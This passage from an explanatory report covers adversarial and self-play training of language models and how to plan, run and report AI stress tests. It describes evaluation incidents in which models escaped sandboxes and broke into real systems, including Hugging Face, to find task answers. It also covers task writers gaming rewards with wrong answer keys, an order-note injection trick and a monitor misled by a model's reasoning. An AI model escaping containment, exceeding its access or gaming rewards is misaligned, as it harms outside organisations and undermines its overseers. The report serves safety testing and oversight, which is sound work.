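| 2 | RoBERTa, trained partly on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa-Large models, trained partly on rounds 1 and 2 | Several kinds of source | 100,459 |

In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of statements. Other people confirmed the writer's label in only some of these cases, which made up 18.33% of all statements. More than a third of the apparent failures may therefore have been mistakes by the writers or unclear statements.

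Later rounds also depend on what the model learned in earlier ones. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* points out that if a model learns to handle numbers from the first round, writers will fool it with numbers less often in the second, and fewer such examples will enter the data. The dataset therefore reflects the weaknesses of a particular series of models and may differ from what ordinary users write.

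According to *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), earlier studies found that a few rounds of adversarial data collection noticeably reduce a model's errors but leave many problems. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such data help more than ordinary data by randomly assigning people to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of test sets from other sources.

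The writers were randomly assigned, so differences between them are unlikely to explain this result. A more likely reason is that people trying to fool a model write unusual questions, so a model trained on those questions has fewer common ones to learn from. The result is fairly strong evidence against assuming that harder examples are better training data, although it covers only question answering with models from 2021 or earlier.

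### Why tasks should be neither trivial nor impossible

In self-play for language models, one model writes a question and an answer key, and a solver attempts the question several times. The solver receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. The writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The writer and solver can be the same model with different prompts.

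Suppose the solver succeeds with probability p. Its average reward is p. A success is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it, so the variance of the reward is

- p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. This variance matters because a common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If four of eight attempts succeed, training makes those four answers more likely and the other four less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

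| Chance of success, p | Variance, p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight attempts get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

But a 50% success rate doesn't guarantee that a task is useful. A solver asked which way a coin landed will be right half the time no matter how long it trains. The variance shows only whether the rewards differ, and a useful task must also contain something the solver can learn.

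### SPICE: questions drawn from documents

A model that writes both the questions and the answer keys from memory can train itself on its own mistakes. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the task writer a document and has it write a question whose answer is in the text. The same model, acting as the solver, then makes eight attempts at the question without seeing the document. The writer's reward is highest, at 1, when four attempts are right. It falls to 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all. The writer receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formed question.

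Given a passage about the solar system, the writer asked for the Moon's diameter early in training. Later, it gave the size and distance of another planet's moon and asked how far away a star would have to be for a perfect eclipse.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on 20,000 documents and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks. For comparison, they trained the same models on questions written by Qwen3-32B-Instruct, a stronger model kept fixed during training, and with two earlier self-play methods. In R-Zero, a model writes questions without documents. In Absolute Zero, a model writes programming tasks, and the answers are checked by running code. The table gives average scores over the 11 benchmarks.

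| Model | Before training | Fixed strong writer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first each time, but the fixed writer produced most of the same gain on Qwen3-4B-Base (7.2 of 9.1 points). The exact margins need replication because, for OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score equals the best of the other methods to one decimal place on seven of the 11 benchmarks, which would be surprising in independent training runs.

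SPICE also tested four rewards for the writer on Qwen3-4B-Base. Rewarding the writer equally for every question that was neither trivial nor impossible gave an average score of 41.4. R-Zero's reward gave 43.6 and SPICE's own gave 44.9, and both peak when the solver succeeds half the time. This supports aiming for questions of intermediate difficulty. The fourth reward, which rises as the solver fails more often, isn't a clean test because its listed scores are the same as those of the whole Absolute Zero method on every benchmark.

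### Seirênes: the same problem with a misleading hint

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, leave the problem alone and change the text around it. One model plays both sides. It first attempts a mathematics problem eight times, then writes two misleading hints for it, and then attempts the problem eight times with each hint. The hint writer's reward is

- success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

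If the model solves the problem seven times out of eight without the hint and three times out of eight with it, the hint writer's reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the model solves it only once in eight attempts without the hint, the reward can't exceed 1/8, so the hint writer gains little from problems that are already too hard. The model also trains on its attempts at the original problem. The answer key comes from an existing collection of problems, so there is no risk of the hint writer producing a wrong one.

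The hints usually start with a correct step and then add a false assumption, for example that a figure is symmetrical. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks. They gave two standard reinforcement learning methods, DAPO and Dr.GRPO, the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | Best standard method, same budget | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
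| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

Memorization is unlikely to explain the gains, because scores also rose on contests held after the models' release. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the 2026 AIME papers rose from 56.8% to 70.8%. After training, this model was also less easily distracted. Irrelevant text generated by another model lowered its accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on three benchmarks, compared with 10.5 before training. Almost all of this improvement came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, and there was none on school word problems.

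The hints have to keep changing. The team also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on fixed hints written in advance by Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, and this helped less than Seirênes did. The fixed hints cut the success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of steps in the first half of training and in only 1.0% in the second half. The evolving hints did so in 18.4% of steps in the first half and 20.4% in the second.

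### How much of the gain comes from the adversary?

Two other self-play projects have useful controls. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The task writer starts from an answer and searches for facts to build a difficult question from. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents PasoDoble, which trains two separate models, one to write mathematics questions from reference texts and the other to solve them. Each row below compares an adapting adversary with a control that trains the solver without one. The rows use different benchmarks, so scores aren't comparable across rows.

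| Method and model | Before | Control | Adapting adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 (fixed, stronger writer) | 44.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 44.2 (fixed writer) | 49.5 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.5 (after training on the answer format) | 46.8 (fixed writer) | 51.2 |
| Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 53.7 (standard training) | 58.0 |

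Letting the adversary adapt added 1.9 to 5.3 points, a fifth to two thirds of the total gain. SPICE's figure may understate the value of adapting, because its fixed writer was a much larger model. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote and solved the questions, so writing questions also gave it extra practice with the search engine. When they trained only the writing role, the model's score on one set of simple questions still rose from 44.2% to 52.4%. This practice can't explain PasoDoble's result, because its writer and solver are separate models.

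Seirênes controls for computation most directly. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues ran three methods for 40 hours each on identical hardware. One made eight ordinary attempts per problem, another made 24, and Seirênes made eight ordinary attempts and 16 with hints. Seirênes finished with the highest accuracy on the 2025 AIME exams, so the 16 attempts with hints helped more than 16 extra ordinary attempts.

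Large gains over an untrained base model can be misleading, because such a model may be able to find the right answer but fail to present it properly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by rewarding correctly formatted answers at random and giving the others no reward. The solver's average score rose from 24.6 to 32.2, compared with 38.3 under the full method, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on whether the answers were right. Lu and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base by 26.4 points and that of its instruction-trained version by only 8.0, but the two final scores were within a point of each other. Much of the base model's gain probably came from skills that the instruction-trained version already had.

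### How a task writer can cheat

A model that gets more reward when the solver fails its problems can increase that reward by giving a wrong answer key. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini check a sample of PasoDoble's answer keys and grouped the results by how often the solver's answer had matched the key.

| Solver's answers that matched the key | Keys that GPT-5 Mini judged right |
|---|---|
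| All | 90% |
| More than a fifth, but not all | 73% |
| A fifth or fewer | 31% |

Most of the questions that looked hardest had wrong answer keys. PasoDoble discards all of these hardest-looking questions and gives the question writer no reward for them. This removes some good, difficult questions, and about a quarter of the answer keys the solver trains on are still wrong.

Lu and colleagues check each question by giving the solver the documents that the writer found. If the solver can't reach the intended answer, the program rejects the question. A writer can still pass this check with an unclear question. Suppose it has found five biographies and asks "Who was born earliest?" The solver can answer by comparing the five, but someone who can search everything can't know which people the question means. To make such questions more likely to fail, the team added four unrelated documents to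 the check. On simple questions, the average score was 49.5 with no check, 58.5 with the basic check and 60.0 with the four unrelated documents. Adding seven lowered it to 57.8, probably because they confused the solver.

Training can also stop improving a model or make it worse. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it rewards errors that the solver makes consistently. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% and that R-Zero's performance declined after three or four rounds. When Lu and colleagues kept the question writer fixed, the solver soon earned about 90% of the possible reward, and its scores on separate test questions then began to fall. A writer may also keep producing similar questions. PasoDoble gives an extra reward for questions unlike recent ones, and without this reward Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell from 38.3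 to 34.7.

### Narrow tasks and small models

The choice of tasks affects which abilities improve. When Liu and colleagues used only mathematical documents, Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average rose from 40.3 to 53.4, but its general reasoning average rose only from 27.9 to 29.8. With a mix of documents, it averaged 50.6 in mathematics and 35.0 in general reasoning. Seirênes and PasoDoble trained models only on mathematics, so their results are not evidence of a broader gain.

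Training on a narrow task sometimes improves a model at other tasks. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on records of board games that specialised programs had played against themselves. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The language model learned from examples of how strong programs compare moves, without facing an adversary itself. Some of the gain may again come from learning to present answers properly.

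All the self-play results for language models come from fairly small models, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain. PasoDoble used models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, SPICE used 3 to 8 billion, and Lu and colleagues used up to 32 billion. The largest Seirênes model has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The gains don't change consistently with size. PasoDoble's gains generally grew with the model, while Lu and colleagues measured gains of 8.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 2.1 at 14 billion and 3.4 at 32 billion.

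Self-play can also leave serious weaknesses in a very strong model. KataGo had one because neither side in its practice games had learned the ring trick. Likewise, a task writer can train a solver only on the difficulties it finds.

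## How is a stress test planned, run safely and reported?

Testers should write a plan before the first run, because if they choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can make almost any model look good. Suppose an online shop wants a language model to handle refunds by chatting with customers, looking up their orders and changing a database. The shop needs to know whether the model can do this without staff approval.

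### The written plan

The testers might write:

- Claim: the agent can handle refunds of up to €200 without staff approval.
- Operating conditions: chats in English, with one fixed version of the model, prompt and tools. Some customers are confused or angry, and the order database sometimes times out.
- Threat model: the attacker has an ordinary customer account, can write anything in the chat or in the notes on an order, and sees only the agent's replies.
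- Failure criteria: the final database differs from the correct one, or a reply breaks the shop's written policy.
- Budget: 400 ordinary cases with five runs each, and 50 attack goals with up to 200 conversations each. At ten cents per conversation, this costs at most €1,200.
- Stopping rule: finish every planned run whatever the early results, but stop at once if the agent reaches any system outside the test.

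The plan has two parts because the claim combines two of OpenAI's three kinds of claim, capability on ordinary cases and safeguard performance under attack. The testers also need a severity scale with a limit for each level.

| Severity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The customer has to ask twice | None, but report the rate |
| Moderate | The agent refuses a refund that is due | Moderate or worse failures in under 10% of ordinary runs, even at the top of the 95% interval |
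| Serious | The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids | Attackers achieve at most one of 20 private goals |
| Critical | The agent reveals another customer's data | No cases found |

The first half of the stopping rule prevents the common mistake of ending a test as soon as the score is high enough. Suppose a tester runs each case once, checks the score after every 50 cases, and stops once it is above 90%. An agent whose true success rate is 88% has a 27% chance of passing at the first check, and gets another chance at each later one. If the tester finishes all 400 cases before checking the score, the agent's chance of scoring above 90% is about 9%.

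### Running the baseline and checking the graders

The testers run the ordinary cases first because they need a baseline to measure how much an attack or an outage hurts. A program compares each final database with the correct one, and a second language model judges the replies. Both graders can make mistakes, so people should check a random sample of both the runs marked as successes and those marked as failures, without seeing the graders' verdicts.

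Suppose the graders mark 160 of the 2,000 runs as failures. People read 80 of these and confirm that 60 are failures, which suggests about 120 real failures among the 160. They also read 200 of the 1,840 runs marked as successes and find two failures, which suggests about 18 more. The corrected estimate is 138 failures, or 6.9% of runs instead of 8%. But two failures in 200 are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.1% to 3.6% among the runs marked as successes, so the graders may have missed as few as two failures or as many as 66. Reading more of these runs would reduce the uncertainty.

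The agent's corrected success rate is about 93%. To calculate how far this could be off, the testers first average the five runs of each case, because runs of the same case are not independent evidence about other cases. Then

- standard error = standard deviation of the case averages / √(number of cases)

If the standard deviation is 16 points, the standard error is 16 / √400 = 0.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side of the estimate. Adding the uncertainty from the grader check widens the interval to roughly 91–95%, which is still within the limit.

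The testers then make the same cases harder in steps, for example by making the database time out on 10%, 20% and 40% of calls. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) use such sweeps in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* to find where a model that detects objects in aerial pictures is most fragile. They still regard field data as the gold standard, but collecting it for every condition is expensive.

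### From a successful attack to a retest

Before searching for successful attacks, the testers set aside 20 of the 50 attack goals as a private set. The developers will see every successful attack on the other 30, the open set, but nothing about the private ones. The two sets should require different tricks, because a private goal that differs from an open one only in the order number would show little about how the agent handles new attacks. The testers then try old attacks, run a program that adapts to the agent's replies, and have people attack the agent. Suppose they achieve nine goals, six open and three private.

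The testers rerun each successful attack 20 times on a fresh copy of the database. They leave the original success out of the success rate because they picked the attack for having succeeded. If an attack works in 14 of the 20 reruns, its true success rate is probably between 48% and 85%.

To diagnose a failure, the testers change one thing at a time. Suppose an attack uses an order note claiming that a manager has approved a late refund. In separate tests, they move the same words into the chat, remove the mention of a manager, and change the amount. If the agent grants the refund only when the words are in the order notes, it probably treats everything in the database as coming from the shop. The developers could label notes that customers wrote, and add a rule in program code that blocks late refunds regardless of the model's output.

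The retest has three parts:

1. Replay all nine successful attacks.
2. Search again for all 50 goals.
3. Run 400 new ordinary cases, to check that the agent hasn't started refusing refunds that are due.

If none of the six open attacks still works but one of the three private ones does, the developers have fixed the attacks they saw more thoroughly than the weakness behind them. They learn something about the private set each time they act on one of its results, so the testers have to replace its goals after a few rounds.

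### How the plan changes for peak performance

The shop might instead ask how many difficult disputes the model could resolve if staff checked every answer. This question needs a different plan.

| Part of the plan | Robustness | Peak performance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Threat model and operating conditions | Any prompt, tools or harness costing up to €5 per case |
| Aim of the search | Find failures | Find better setups |
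| A run that fails because of an outage | Counts, since customers will meet outages | Repeat it, since the outage hides ability |
| Most damaging grading error | A missed failure | A false success |
| Use of new cases | Test the repair | Score the chosen setup |
| When to stop | After the planned search | When doubling the budget adds less than one point, or at the €5 limit |

The testers try their setups on practice cases, then run the best one on new disputes. If its capability curve is still rising at €5, they report the score as a lower bound.

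### Two sample results

A short statement for the robustness test could read:

> Version 3.2 of the refund agent handled 93% of runs correctly (95% interval: 91–95%) on 400 new cases in English, each run five times. Attackers with a customer account and 200 conversations per goal achieved one of 20 private goals, a forbidden refund of €35. They did not obtain another customer's data. The test did not cover other languages, refunds above €200 or attackers with more attempts, and other attacks may exist.

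One for the peak-performance test could read:

> With the best of 12 setups and a budget of up to €5 per case, the model resolved 123 of 150 new disputes correctly (82%, 95% interval 75–87%). Doubling the budget from €2.50 had added three percentage points, so a larger budget may improve accuracy further. The result does not show whether the model can work without staff checks or how it responds to dishonest customers.

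The full report should add the dates, the exact versions, how many runs the testers excluded and why, and the results of the grader check. It should also say how rare a failure the test could have detected. For example, if none of the 2,000 ordinary runs revealed another customer's data, the true rate on those cases could still be as high as 0.15%.

### When the test itself causes harm

To measure a model's full ability, testers often remove the safeguards that protect its ordinary users, give it a hard goal and run it thousands of times. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real systems outside the test during cybersecurity tests of this kind.

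OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, several models got around the controls on their internet access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents already had a correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

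OpenAI's usual monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A stopping rule like the shop's would have left less to their judgment.

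After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. The review missed some relevant runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

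### What the reruns changed

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then reran the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. Clearer signs that the systems were real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when testers added signs that nobody had authorised the attacks.

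The reruns also weakened a result that Anthropic had at first cited as grounds for cautious optimism. A research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate against real systems could differ.

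One set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. A grader that reads the refund agent's explanations could make the same mistake, so the program that checks the database should not receive those explanations.

### Containing a full-strength test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers who run its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company also follows them itself:

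- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Check that every task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for one outside the permitted scope.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that there is no access may turn out to be false.
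- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside its scope.

OpenAI made similar changes, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It monitors all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Once someone gives the order, the system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Most of the delay therefore comes from the human decision. Anthropic's live monitor avoids this delay by blocking a flagged action before it runs.

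The first changes did not prevent another OpenAI model from reaching the internet through a misconfiguration on 20 September, as The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports. OpenAI paused training for the rest of the month. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these models found ways out of the isolated machines and that OpenAI then closed those routes.

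The refund agent needs simpler protection. The testers can give it invented customers and a payment service that moves no money, and block it from sending email outside the test.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article covers errors and faults under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It sets no pass mark and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to inform the standards that will fill in the detail.

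Article 15 does not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The dates were delayed partly so that standards would be available first. The amending law, on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission limit these duties for some products whose safety laws already give equal protection. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk group.

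The duty to carry out adversarial testing is separate and already applies. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. It requires their developers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The 2026 amendments did not postpone them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The developer of the refund agent's underlying model may therefore have this duty even if the shop does not.

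### Voluntary guidance and company promises

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage serious risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework.

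NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance that gives testers shared terms for writing a threat model but sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which are more useful for proving properties of small networks than for testing a chat agent. For Article 15, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests keeping documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, both of which the refund test would produce.

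Company frameworks are often less precise than the shop's plan. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage vague wording, since a vague promise is harder to break. More precise promises are possible, since a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.
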